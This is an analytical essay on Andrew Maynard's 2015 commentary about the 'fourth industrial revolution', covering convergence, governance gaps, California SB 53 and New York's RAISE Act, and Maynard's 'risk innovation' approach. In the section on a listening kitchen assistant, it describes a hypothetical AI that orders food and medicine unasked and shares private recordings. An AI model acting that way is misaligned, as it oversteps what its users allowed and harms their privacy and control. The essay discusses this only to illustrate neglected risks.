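# Andrew Maynard's 2015 essay "Navigating the fourth industrial revolution"

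## The essay and the idea of a fourth industrial revolution

"Navigating the fourth industrial revolution" is a two-page commentary that the risk scientist Andrew Maynard published in the journal *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2015 (volume 10, pages 1005–1006). "Fourth industrial revolution" is the World Economic Forum's name for a current wave of change in which digital, physical and biological technologies merge. The Forum, based near Geneva, brings together heads of business and government, most visibly at its January meeting in Davos. Maynard's essay is about the risks of this merging and who should deal with them.

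In *A further reading list on the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Maynard put the essay last among ten texts he recommended to the Forum's readers in January 2016, and highlighted a passage about convergence. Convergence is the combining of technologies from separate fields to do what none could do alone. Maynard writes that researchers, investors, businesses, governments, non-governmental organisations, hobbyists and ordinary citizens are all trying to make use of it, and that this brings great responsibility. He calls the possible harms that a technology faces and helps to create its "risk landscape", and writes that finding a way through it will also have to be a shared task. This account of the essay rests on that passage and Maynard's other writing of the time, not on the full text.

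Maynard moves quickly from the claim that many people make new technologies to the conclusion that many people must oversee them. Yet a handful of agencies write the traffic rules for millions of drivers. His conclusion follows only if no small group of authorities can see or reach enough of what the makers are doing. Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach supply that premise in another text on his list, where they write that no single body can fully govern any of the emerging technologies.

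Maynard came to the subject from physics. He took his doctorate at Cambridge in 1992 with a thesis on ultrafine airborne particles, then studied workers' exposure to aerosols for the British government and the health effects of engineered nanomaterials for the US government. By 2010 he was a professor of risk science at the University of Michigan, and in 2015 he moved to Arizona State University. He wrote about the Forum's idea partly as an insider. His curriculum vitae at Arizona State lists roles at the Forum from 2008 onwards, and a biography from CSPO, the university's think tank on science policy, names him as co-chair of the Forum's Global Agenda Council on Nanotechnology, a post he held from 2014 to 2016.

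### Schwab's four revolutions

The Forum's founder, the economist Klaus Schwab (2016), gives the fullest statement of the idea in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*. He dates the first industrial revolution from about 1760 to about 1840, when steam engines and railways brought in mechanical production. The second began in the late 19th century and made mass production possible through electricity and the assembly line. The third started in the 1960s with semiconductors and mainframe computers and continued with personal computers and the internet.

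Schwab dates the fourth industrial revolution from the turn of this century. Among its features he lists a mobile internet that reaches almost everywhere, small and cheap sensors, and artificial intelligence (AI) with machine learning. Gene sequencing, nanotechnology, renewable energy and quantum computing are advancing at the same time, and Schwab considers it decisive that all of these technologies fuse and act on one another. In one of his examples, designers combine computer-aided design, 3D printing, materials engineering and synthetic biology to make objects that can change and adapt as living things do.

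He acknowledges that some academics see these changes as part of the third revolution, but he gives three reasons for calling them a fourth. The first is velocity, since the change is exponential and earlier changes were linear. The second is breadth and depth, since many technologies combine and alter "who" people are as well as what they do. The third is what he calls systems impact, the transformation of whole countries, companies and industries at once.

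Readers often confuse Schwab's fourth industrial revolution with "Industrie 4.0", a German manufacturing programme. According to *The Vision of “Industrie 4.0” in the Making* (Pfeiffer, 2017), Henning Kagermann, president of the German National Academy of Science and Engineering, the AI professor Wolfgang Wahlster, and Wolf-Dieter Lukas of the federal research ministry launched that term at the Hannover trade fair in 2011. They envisioned factories where each part on a production line would carry a transponder signalling its location and remaining work to the machines, so that a plant could make customised goods to order. The programme's backers already described this as the fourth industrial revolution, after mechanisation, electricity and IT. Schwab also called his revolution the fourth, but extended the idea well beyond the factory, to genes, materials, government and personal identity.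 *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Philbeck and Davis, 2019), written by members of the Forum's staff, makes the same distinction and treats the German programme as one component of the larger idea.

The World Economic Forum's own use of the phrase goes back at least to the autumn of 2015. The overview of its Davos programme, which mentions the Forum's October summit in Abu Dhabi as still to come, already gives the theme as "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution". Schwab opened the Abu Dhabi meeting and, as The National reported, told an audience of about 1,000 not to underestimate the transformation ahead. On 26 October the Forum held a session there on the new industrial revolution, with Maynard on the panel beside the president of Estonia and IBM's chief innovation officer. Maynard warned that the change would end in "multiple trainwrecks" unless people had a say in how it went.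 The World Economic Forum's press release, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution ‘is already here’* (2015), quotes him as adding that "We are really bad at this." He wanted more work across disciplines, since without it nobody would understand who stood to be harmed and how.

The World Economic Forum publicly announced the Davos theme on 10 November, according to its list of press releases. In *What is the theme of Davos 2016?* (2015), Chantanayingyong, the Forum's head of media, listed among the meeting's central questions how governments could build institutions able to make decisions when problems are more complex and fast-moving than before. On 12 December, Schwab set out the idea in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. His book came out on 15 January 2016, according to the Forum's *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), five days before the Davos meeting opened. Maynard's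 essay is dated 2015, so it cannot be a reply to the book. The Forum's own discussions, in which he took part, are its more likely background.

### Maynard's review of the book

Maynard reviewed Schwab's book separately from the essay. He posted the review on his blog the day the book was released, and it also ran as *The fourth industrial revolution* in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public. He begins with Bill Joy, the computer scientist who warned in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. Maynard observes that Schwab sees the same close connection between technology and society but is far more hopeful about it. He calls Schwab's vision broad and engaging, and thinks the book is worth reading, mainly because it introduces senior decision-makers to a world they may not know but should.

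Maynard complains that Schwab seems unaware of earlier work on the subject. For decades, scientists, lawyers, ethicists, policymakers and campaigners had worked on how a society can steer new technologies, from genetically modified organisms to nanotechnology and geoengineering. They developed technology assessment, which forecasts what a technology may bring and prepares responses, and anticipatory governance, which builds foresight and public values into research before a technology's effects are fixed. They also developed responsible innovation, in which innovators anticipate consequences and involve the people affected during development. Maynard finds little of this work in Schwab's book, which to him reads as if "written in a vacuum". He suspects the omission is partly due to the book's intended audience, the leaders who attend Davos. The reading list he compiled that month covers much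 of what he found missing, including David Guston on anticipatory governance and Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten on responsible innovation.

Maynard has a stake in the matter. He cites his own university's centres as evidence of the neglected work, and he wants Schwab's readers to know about ideas including risk innovation, his own proposal to approach risk as inventively as entrepreneurs approach products. Elizabeth Garbee made the same complaint in Slate (2016) after the Davos meeting, but she wrote for Future Tense, a series that Slate runs with Maynard's university, Arizona State, so her opinion is hardly independent.

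Even so, the charge has a basis in Schwab's text. In his opening chapter, he calls the institutional framework for governing innovation "inadequate at best and, at worst, absent altogether", and does not mention the people who had been trying to build one. Maynard agrees that there is a gap, writing that the distance between what technology can do and what people can responsibly handle had kept growing since Joy's article. Nicholas Davis (2019) of the Forum credits Maynard with the advice to learn from anticipatory governance and responsible innovation in *What is the fourth industrial revolution?*, a text whose figures suggest it dates from early 2016.

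### Is there a fourth revolution?

Garbee's article mainly attacks the label "fourth industrial revolution". She traces it to 1940, when Albert Carr used it for modern communications. Later writers applied it to atomic energy in 1948, electronics in 1955, computers in the 1970s and information in 1984. This record is a reason to distrust people who announce fourth industrial revolutions, though it doesn't show whether the latest of them is right. Her point about speed is more damaging. Anything that grows by a constant fraction grows exponentially, so exponential growth does not distinguish one period of technology from another. Another weakness in Schwab's evidence on speed is that it relies on the internet, which he assigns to the third revolution. He contrasts the internet, which spread around the world in under a decade, with the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe.

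Ian Moll, an education scholar in Johannesburg, makes the most detailed case for continuity in *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’* (Moll, 2023). He listed every technology assigned to the fourth revolution in more than 320 websites and about 150 journal articles, then traced the origins of the most popular ones. The first digitally programmed industrial robot went to work in 1961. Frank Rosenblatt built an artificial neural network that could learn patterns in 1957. In the early 1980s, staff at Carnegie Mellon University wired up a drinks machine so that they could check its stock from their desks, an early example of the "internet of things". Moll concludes that all of these technologies grew gradually out of the digital revolution.

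He also reports an objection to Schwab's central claim, raised by the economic writer Jeremy Rifkin in January 2016. Rifkin argued that digital technology turns things into information and connects them in networks. If so, the third revolution has been blurring the physical, digital and biological for decades, at ever lower cost, and Schwab is mistaking this for a new revolution.

Schwab cites the speed, scope and impact of the changes as his three reasons for counting a fourth revolution separately. He grants that computers and networks are not new, but holds that they have become so much more sophisticated and integrated that the result is a break. Rifkin accepts that all three have increased, but denies that the increase amounts to a new revolution. They disagree about how large a difference in degree must be to count as a new revolution, and neither offers a threshold.

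Moll's genealogies do not provide one either. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, half a century before Schwab's first revolution begins, but nobody concludes from this that the first revolution did not happen. Moll's evidence on AI is also dated. The journal accepted his article in July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and his history of machine learning stops at chess computers and the voice assistants in phones.

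*The Fourth Industrial Revolution has arrived* (Marwala, 2023) replied to Moll in the same issue. Tshilidzi Marwala, then head of the University of Johannesburg, concedes that much of the technology evolved out of the third revolution but argues that a revolution is defined by its wider impact, citing the rush to remote work and teaching during the COVID-19 pandemic. This is a fair criticism of Moll, who had considered only technology. It is a weaker case for a fourth revolution, because video calls and online courses run on the networks of the third. Marwala also takes the spread of the phrase through business, politics and universities as a sign that the revolution exists, but by that reasoning Carr would have been right in 1940 if his phrase had caught on.

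Philbeck and Davis defend the term on more modest grounds. They admit that it is not especially academic and leave historians to settle how the periods should be divided. They describe the concept as deliberately normative, meant to get people to act together, which is probably the best way to understand it.

Maynard can discuss the risks of complex technology without numbering industrial revolutions. In March 2015, months before the Abu Dhabi summit, his *Responsible development of new technologies critical in complex, connected world* (Maynard, 2015) began with the Indian blackout of July 2012. An overloaded power line in Madhya Pradesh tripped at one in the afternoon, others failed as the grid began compensating, and within three minutes an estimated 600 million people or more had lost power. Maynard used the collapse of the electricity grid, a product of Schwab's second revolution, to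 show how exposed everyone is to chaotic failure in complex technological systems.

Maynard's argument does depend on the claim that technologies in combination can do harm that nobody would foresee by studying each of them alone. In *The dark side of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, published by the World Economic Forum in November 2015, Espen Barth Eide and Anja Kaspersen, two of the Forum's security specialists, relayed much the same warning from experts. One of Moll's arguments does apply to this claim. Moll writes that technologies converge in every era, and he finds little evidence of any grand convergence now. If technologies do converge in every era, Maynard has to show either that present combinations are faster or more tightly bound up with social life than earlier ones, or that the older ways of governing technology never coped well with convergence.

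## Why converging technologies are said to outrun governance

Around the time of the essay, Maynard argued that governance fails to keep up with converging technologies. Governance here means the laws, standards, institutions and customs by which a society steers a technology. Technologies from separate fields are combining, and the combinations can do harm that none of the parts would do alone. Lawmakers wrote the existing rules for earlier technologies, which they could treat separately, so people who rely on those rules will miss or misjudge the new harms.

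The first step in the argument appears in CSPO's *Why we need Risk Innovation* (2015), which announced a seminar Maynard gave on 18 November 2015. The announcement lists technologies that had caused concern over the previous fifteen years, from nanotechnology to gene editing and AI, and calls them "the mere vanguard of a much larger issue: converging technologies".

Maynard took the second step in a March 2015 article on India's blackout, which the World Economic Forum reprinted as *Why we must develop new technologies responsibly* (2015). He traced how the Forum's ten emerging technologies for the year depend on one another. AI influences the development of computer chips that mimic the brain, and those chips influence AI. The chips also matter for drones, robots and the digital genome, which is linked back to AI through precise genetic engineering. He concluded that studying the risks of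 one technology at a time would not prevent a catastrophic failure.

Maynard supplied the other two steps in January 2016, in *Thinking innovatively about the risks of technology innovation*. Regulations, he writes, are "inevitably built around previous technologies", such as gadgets that do not communicate through the internet. When something new arrives, the impulse is to force it into the existing framework, where it usually fits badly. This leaves developers uncertain and hides possible dangers. Maynard names kinds of product that fit badly, among them wearable devices and cloud-based AI, but he names no regulation that failed because of it, so his third step needs evidence from elsewhere.

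### Maynard's three examples

The seminar announcement describes three combinations of technologies. The first, everyday objects connected to the internet, was already creating security weaknesses. The second, language-processing software combined with data processors and 3D printing, might help small makers develop robots faster. The third pairs AI-assisted biological design with "cloud-sourced gene editing" (roughly, genetic changes that a customer orders online).

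The biological example is the most serious. Suppose someone uses AI software to design a new protein and orders the DNA for it from a company that makes DNA to specification. In 2015, nobody in the United States regulated the design stage. That year, the legal scholar Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach wrote in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that no agency had jurisdiction over the potential risks of AI or any programme to address them.

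More rules applied to the biology. In 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services asked DNA suppliers to check their customers and compare each order with the genes of listed pathogens and toxins, but suppliers could decline. Federal law required laboratories to register before holding the listed pathogens. Institutions that received research money from the National Institutes of Health had to follow its safety guidelines for work with engineered DNA, which included review by a local committee.

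These checks work when an order resembles a known danger or the customer belongs to a supervised institution. But a design program might produce a harmful sequence unlike any known danger, for a customer who works alone. The supplier would find no match and ship the order. The software's developer would never see the order, and the supplier might never learn what the molecule was for. They could all follow the rules without anyone being responsible for judging what the finished molecule does.

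The gap is narrower than this suggests, because US law already prohibited biological weapons however people made them. The OECD's *Nanotechnology in the Context of Technology Convergence* (2014) distinguishes the use of a technique, which laws against human cloning prohibit, from research on it, which they allow. A rule about use still applies when someone reaches the same result with a new combination of tools, whereas a list of dangerous sequences soon becomes incomplete. Maynard's third step is therefore right about lists and definitions of products but much weaker for bans on outcomes. Still, a ban does little about accidents, and it prevents deliberate harm only if the authorities can deter or catch the person responsible.

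### What the blackout explains

Maynard uses India's 2012 blackout to explain why understanding a system's parts is not enough to predict how the whole will behave. An engineer could have known everything about one power line without foreseeing the collapse, because each failure shifted load onto the other lines. Maynard writes that such systems look stable and predictable, then suddenly stop behaving that way.

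The comparison suits his networked objects, where an attacker who gets into one weak device may be able to reach others. It suits AI and genetic engineering less well. Researchers in each field rely on the other's tools and findings, but a failed genetics experiment does not shut down an AI system within minutes. The danger in the biological example is that a person can move from one technology to the next without meeting a check, which is not a cascade. Maynard treats both as effects of complexity, though they call for different remedies. A grid operator needs spare capacity and ways to isolate a fault, while a DNA supplier needs to know what an order is for.

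There is better evidence that faults can belong to a combination. Laura Luebbert described one in a June 2026 article published by Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude. She and her team asked several AI research agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, to retrieve genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a database virologists use for surveillance and to develop diagnostic tests. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. The trouble arose when the agents used a database that was not designed for them. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the team added gget virus, a tool that retrieves the data in a fixed and repeatable way. This supports Maynard's second step, but it is also reassuring, because the team found the fault by testing the combination and fixed it by adding one tool.

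### Is convergence too vague an idea?

The OECD's 2014 report distinguishes "converging technologies", a phrase that policymakers use for broad visions, from "technology convergence", which happens when researchers or firms join particular technologies. The visions attract money and attention, but they are so open-ended that firms cannot tell which products to invest in, and each may wait for another to move first. The OECD saw this happen with lab-on-a-chip devices. In sensors for food safety, it found plenty of research but little product development. It suggested that policy might do better to focus on a particular research field, production chain or practical use.

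Warnings about converging technologies can be as vague as the promises that worried the OECD. Ten emerging technologies form 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, so a regulator who hears only that they are all converging does not know which combinations to examine first.

Maynard can answer that his three examples are specific combinations of technologies. The OECD also accepted that convergence may force lawmakers to respond quickly and in several areas at once. Winickoff (2018), writing for the same organisation, went further and said that innovation was harder to govern because technology had become "more complex, pervasive, and convergent". The objection still limits what Maynard can claim, because regulators can act on his argument only when somebody names the technologies involved and how they might cause harm.

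### Stretching and coordinating the old rules

Another response to Maynard is to repair existing governance. Such plans for converging technologies date back at least to 2007, and ranged from adapting existing regulations and organisations to writing new rules and making international agreements. Kalenzi (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain*, similarly recommends that governments first check whether existing law covers the new problem and amend it where necessary. He recommends new, more agile rules where the old ones are completely outdated, as he thinks they may be for self-driving vehicles or the use of AI to influence politics.

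Marchant and Wallach's answer is to coordinate governance through a committee for each emerging technology. The committee would collect information on existing rules, look for gaps and overlaps, and bring companies, agencies and campaigners together. It would try "soft law" first, such as codes of conduct and voluntary standards, and turn to legislation only if these were not enough. Representatives of the committees would also meet in a council, partly to spot problems that arise from convergence.

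This objection to Maynard is only partial, because Marchant and Wallach share his diagnosis. They call traditional regulation "too slow, ossified, and limited" to oversee emerging technologies comprehensively. Their plan also keeps the division he complains about, since it gives each technology its own committee and leaves convergence to a council above them. In the biological example, the AI committee and the synthetic biology committee could each do good work while the council had no power over either the software developer or the DNA supplier. Marchant and Wallach admit that soft law is generally unenforceable, and they leave open where the committees would get their money and authority.

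Marchant and Wallach's article helps explain why governance should struggle now if technologies have always converged, a question that Moll's history of technology raised. They say that a single agency and a limited group of companies and campaigners could once deal with most problems, such as asbestos at work or the safety of medical devices. They add that regulators were often overstretched even then, and point to the thousands of chemicals on sale that nobody had tested or reviewed. On this evidence, the old system was already weak and convergence made it worse.

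In *World Economic Forum highlights risks of emerging technologies* (January 2015), Maynard acknowledged a considerable international effort on governance but considered it nowhere near sufficient. That view is easier to defend than the seminar's warning of an "unregulated risk Wild West".

### Will there be time to adapt?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) offer a more fundamental challenge in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations, and they argue that different factors limit the speed of each stage. They therefore expect transformative effects to take decades, as with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, and people and institutions to keep control. If they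 are right, the poor fit between old rules and new technologies is a temporary problem that legislators have time to correct.

A technology that spreads slowly through an economy can still cause harm early, because one customer with a dangerous design could do damage however few others used the same tools. It can also fail suddenly later. Electricity took decades to spread, and the Indian grid still collapsed in minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this by recommending resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Maynard also wanted a resilient future and did not want to stop emerging technologies, so the disagreement is mostly about urgency. How urgent the problem is depends on how long legislators take, and American AI law now provides some evidence on that.

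### Two AI laws

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, almost ten years after Maynard's seminar. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version in March 2026. The California law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several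 kinds of model behaviour, such as giving expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the definition and the threshold almost word for word.

Both laws support Maynard's third step, because legislators in two large states concluded that existing rules were not enough for AI and wrote new ones. The laws count against the fourth step if it means that governance cannot catch up. They even address a risk that spans two technologies, since an AI developer must now consider what its model could help someone do in a biology laboratory. But ten years is a long delay, and the laws cover only part of Maynard's biological example.

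Neither law would cover a specialised program that only designs proteins, since it is not a general-purpose model. A general model trained with too little computing to qualify would also be exempt, whatever it could do. The DNA supplier has no duties under either law. Both laws also exclude harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. This fairly protects developers from blame for other people's products, but if a general model, a design program and a supplier each contribute a little to the harm, lawyers may have to argue over whether the model's contribution was material.

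A harmless version of Maynard's example already exists. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported in August 2026 that Claude had designed small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. Claude succeeded with 14 of 15 targets, and between 22 and 35 percent of its designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 percent in typical current practice. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. This physical stage still takes weeks, a delay of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. It is also a natural place for a safety check, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires one there.

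Enforcement is also uncertain. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. New York goes somewhat further by giving the task to an office in its Department of Financial Services and requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

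The laws provide for their own revision. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. Its assignment does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, or laboratories and DNA suppliers. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law, starting in January 2028.

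### The search for a new enzyme

Anthropic formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026, built a laboratory for it, and announced a first result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). CRISPR, an odd repeating pattern that scientists noticed in the DNA of bacteria, became the basis of modern gene editing. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that about 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database. They were looking for systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed these to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One system, whose function was still unknown, sits beside an array of DNA repeats that resembles CRISPR.

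The project is strong evidence for Maynard's first step, since one company combined AI, genetic data and laboratory experiments within about half a year, but it is not evidence of the physical harm he feared. If the model passed the computing threshold, SB 53 requires Anthropic to cover the model's internal use in its published plan and to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The company does not have to report a biological discovery, and it is hard to see why an enzyme with no known function should count as a catastrophic risk.

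The complaint that did follow was about credit. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic describes its scientists' role as "only high-level direction". It also told The New York Times in September that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

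Even if Anthropic is right on every point, the dispute could hardly have arisen from either technology alone. Biologists now bring unpublished work to an AI system whose maker also runs a competing biology laboratory. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with large-scale deaths, injuries and property damage, and biosafety rules deal with dangerous organisms, but none of them covers a scientist who fears losing credit for a discovery.

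## Risk innovation, the new approach Maynard proposed

Conventional risk assessment rarely counts the professional standing a scientist could lose by losing credit for a discovery. Assessors estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, usually in terms of health, the environment or money. The simplest method is to multiply the two. If one household in a thousand loses $500 to a fault each year, the risk is 50 cents per household per year. This works well for faults with a long record, but badly for losses that nobody knows how to measure.

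Maynard wanted to widen what counts as a loss, and he called his approach "risk innovation". He became director of Arizona State University's Risk Innovation Lab on 3 August 2015, the day he joined the university, according to his curriculum vitae there. *For tech innovation to succeed, we need parallel innovation* (Maynard, 2015), published on 7 September, begins with Google's plan for a pill that would send magnetic nanoparticles into the bloodstream to help manage disease. He also wrote a two-page commentary, "Why we need risk innovation", for the same volume of *Nature Nanotechnology* as the essay. The passage he later highlighted from the essay does not name risk innovation, but it mentions a "risk landscape", a phrase he also uses when explaining the approach.

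### Risk as a threat to value

Maynard gave a fuller account of risk innovation in January 2016, in the article where he complained that regulators build rules around older technologies. People usually define innovation as creating value that someone will pay for, so Maynard defines risk as a threat to value. His list of what people value includes health, possessions, jobs and profit, but also professional standing, cultural and social identity, equality, lifestyle, deeply held beliefs and a sense of worth.

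Maynard compares risk to a market. A new product needs buyers, and their counterparts in risk are the people, communities and organisations that have something under threat and would invest in protecting it, including the developers themselves. A developer who ignores the others may threaten "what people are prepared to fight for".

The comparison gives a company a selfish reason to care about other people's losses. Maynard and Scragg later explained why in *The Ethical and Responsible Development and Application of Advanced Brain Machine Interfaces* (2019). If a product threatens a community's privacy, or people merely believe that it does, they may turn against the product, lose trust in the technology and refuse to adopt it.

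In June 2016, *Let's ask a different question* (Maynard, 2016) extended the idea to value that does not exist yet. Self-driving cars might eventually prevent tens of thousands of road deaths, so failing to develop them is also a risk. But they might also weaken human responsibility and spoil the enjoyment of driving.

### An AI assistant that listens

One of Maynard's examples in the June article is the AI assistants expected to follow Amazon's Echo and Apple's Siri. These would combine listening devices, cloud computing and internet-connected objects to understand ordinary conversation and act on it. He asks what happens when they share private conversations with others, or decide on their own what is best for someone.

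Maynard does not list who would be affected, but his approach is easy to apply to an imaginary family with a voice assistant in the kitchen. The device listens all day, orders food and medicine without being asked, and sends recordings to its manufacturer, which shares some of them with advertisers.

| Who is affected | What they value | What threatens it | What a conventional assessment would record | What it would leave out |
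|---|---|---|---|---|
| The family | Privacy, free choice, health and money | The manufacturer shares a conversation about an illness, or the assistant orders the wrong medicine | Stolen card details, harm from the medicine, electrical faults | Unease at home and the loss of control over everyday decisions |
| A cleaner who works in the house | Dignity and her employer's good opinion | Her employer plays back a private phone call | Lost wages, if she loses her job | Humiliation, and the fact that she never agreed to the recording |
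| A relative who cannot use her hands | Independence | The manufacturer withdraws the assistant | The cost of paying a carer | The self-respect she gets from running her own home |
| The manufacturer | Profit and reputation | Customers learn about the sharing and return their devices | Fines, lawsuits and refunds | The loss of trust that can come before anyone proves a breach of the law |

Maynard's approach adds to conventional risk assessment. An engineer still has to work out how easily a thief could steal the card details. Maynard and Scragg leave cyber security off their list of neglected risks because most conventional risks already have established methods, but they include privacy and loss of agency.

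### The worksheet and its trial

The approach was loose at first. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which hosted a talk by Maynard at its 2018 conference in Cambridge, summarised risk innovation as "more a mindset than a methodology". By then his team was building tools for entrepreneurs. In ASU College of Global Futures' *Why Risk Innovation is critical to the futures we aspire to* (2020), Maynard recalls that the idea began with his entrepreneurial students at Michigan. The team launched a Risk Innovation Accelerator in 2017 and renamed it the Risk Innovation Nexus in 2019. Its seed funding was running out by late 2020, though the tools stayed free to use.

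The most basic tool is the Risk Innovation Planner, a two-page online worksheet that takes one to two hours to complete. Users write down what matters to their company, its investors, its customers and the communities it affects. They match these entries with 18 "orphan risks", which are hard to measure and easy to ignore, such as loss of agency, damage to trust, and other people's misuse of a technology. Then they consider how each threat could hold the company back and what to do next.

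*Successfully Bridging Innovation and Application* (Maynard, Oye and colleagues, 2024) reports the only known trial of risk innovation, carried out with a US research centre that develops ways to preserve organs, tissues and embryos for much longer than is now possible. A sudden increase in storage time could disrupt the system that matches donated organs with patients, because that system depends on organs lasting only a short time.

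The team held three 90-minute workshops, on food, human health and biodiversity. They invited 18 of the centre's 36 partner organisations, and 16 sent a total of 17 people. Participants had 15 minutes to name what each group valued, with 73 suggestions to choose from, and another 15 to match their answers to the orphan risks. The researchers then grouped the answers and scored each risk from 1 to 10 by how often it came up. Five risks scored at least 5 in every workshop: ethics, public perception, regulation, reputation, and rare events with a large impact. Participants worried more about privacy in the human health workshop than in the biodiversity one.

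These results show that busy people can complete the exercise and that their answers differ between fields. They do not show that participants noticed anything they would otherwise have missed, because the researchers supplied the list of risks and had no comparison group using another method. The researchers also did not follow the organisations to see whether anyone made a different decision. Maynard and colleagues call the approach "highly effective in providing insights", but acknowledge that they did not design the study to prove a positive impact. Maynard also led the workshops himself, although the method being tested was his own. A more convincing trial would give the worksheet to some companies and not to others, then compare the problems each group ran into.

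### How it differs from earlier approaches

Before Maynard, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten had also looked beyond health and money. Their 2013 paper, *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, set out four dimensions, which they developed partly through their work with a British geoengineering project. Anticipation means thinking ahead about what an innovation might do. Reflexivity requires innovators to examine their own assumptions, and inclusion brings other people into the discussion. Responsiveness requires innovators to change course because of what they learn.

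Owen (2014) points out in *Towards a Framework for Responsible Innovation* that responsible innovation also covers the purposes of innovation. The manufacturer of the kitchen assistant would have to ask whether anyone needs a machine that listens all day, and be willing to drop the idea. With risk innovation, the company starts from what it already wants to achieve and looks for what might get in the way. Sheila Jasanoff, whose article on "technologies of humility" comes first on Maynard's reading list, objects to this habit in risk analysis generally. She argues in Rathenau Instituut's *Sheila Jasanoff* that risk analysts almost always accept a new technology without questioning why people need it. Maynard does ask what society would lose without a technology, but that is a different question from whether a particular product is worth having.

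Maynard and Garbee (2019), in *Responsible innovation in a culture of entrepreneurship*, argue that the four dimensions of responsible innovation do not necessarily produce responsible behaviour "in the harsh light of commercial reality", although entrepreneurs could build on them. A founder with little money and a product to launch may well have an hour for a worksheet but no time for a long public consultation.

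Anticipatory governance, which David Guston advocated in a 2008 article on Maynard's reading list, starts earlier than risk innovation, while scientists are still doing the research. In the case of the voice assistant, the institutions behind speech-recognition research would consider eavesdropping, and ask the public about it, before any company had a device to sell. Risk innovation mainly helps the company that comes later, when some important choices may already be hard to undo.

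The framework most similar to Maynard's idea is that of the International Risk Governance Council, a Swiss foundation set up in 2003. IRGC (2017) defines risk by its consequences for "something that humans value", which is nearly Maynard's definition. The Council's *White Paper on Risk Governance*, first published in 2005, had already defined risk this way before Maynard's articles appeared. It also paired the technical assessment of a risk with a "concern assessment", a study of what the people involved think and fear.

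The Council's framework also has a step that Maynard's lacks. After assessors study the harms and concerns, decision-makers judge whether the risk is acceptable, tolerable if someone reduces it, or intolerable. They might tolerate the assistant if it has a physical off switch and keeps recordings inside the house. A company using Maynard's worksheet both assesses and manages the risk, but the Council wanted to separate these responsibilities so that both would be carried out more objectively and accountably.

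Maynard's approach is much cheaper and quicker, but the Council's history shows how hard it is to prove that even a well-known framework works. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped run the Council, review its twenty years in *The International Risk Governance Council* and admit that its influence was difficult to measure beyond anecdotes. Professional guidelines do cite the framework, and researchers in China have applied it to problems from pollution to campus bullying. The Council struggled to find new funding in its later years and has since closed.

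### Conflicts, unequal means and enforcement

Maynard writes that his approach makes it easier to weigh the dangers of developing a technology against those of holding it back, but he does not explain how to do so or give a rule for weighing one value against another. This objection follows from his June 2016 article, not from a published critic. In the article, he says that the dangers of new technologies are "sometimes conflicting". In the imaginary household, for example, the cleaner wants the assistant switched off, but the disabled relative needs it on.

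Weighing harms is easier when they are of the same kind. Morgan and colleagues describe a 2016 conference report by the Council suggesting that it might be best to put self-driving cars on the road once they are somewhat safer than human drivers, since people would also die while waiting for perfect cars. That argument compares deaths with deaths, but nobody has a common unit for a cleaner's dignity and a disabled woman's independence.

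Neither Maynard nor the Council offers a formula for weighing losses. Maynard could fairly reply that people cannot weigh a loss until they have noticed it, and that a formula would only hide a political choice behind a number. But the Council makes this weighing a separate step and expects decision-makers to explain the trade-offs, while Maynard leaves it to the company, which has the most to gain from deciding in its own favour.

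The comparison with a market creates another problem, which also does not come from a published critic. If risk matters when people are willing to invest in protecting something, people with little to invest may go unprotected. The cleaner may care about her privacy as much as her employer does, but she cannot afford a lawyer and cannot risk losing her job by complaining. Maynard clearly does not want this outcome, since he includes equality among the things people value, and social justice is one of the 18 orphan risks. People can also invest effort instead of money, by protesting or organising a boycott.

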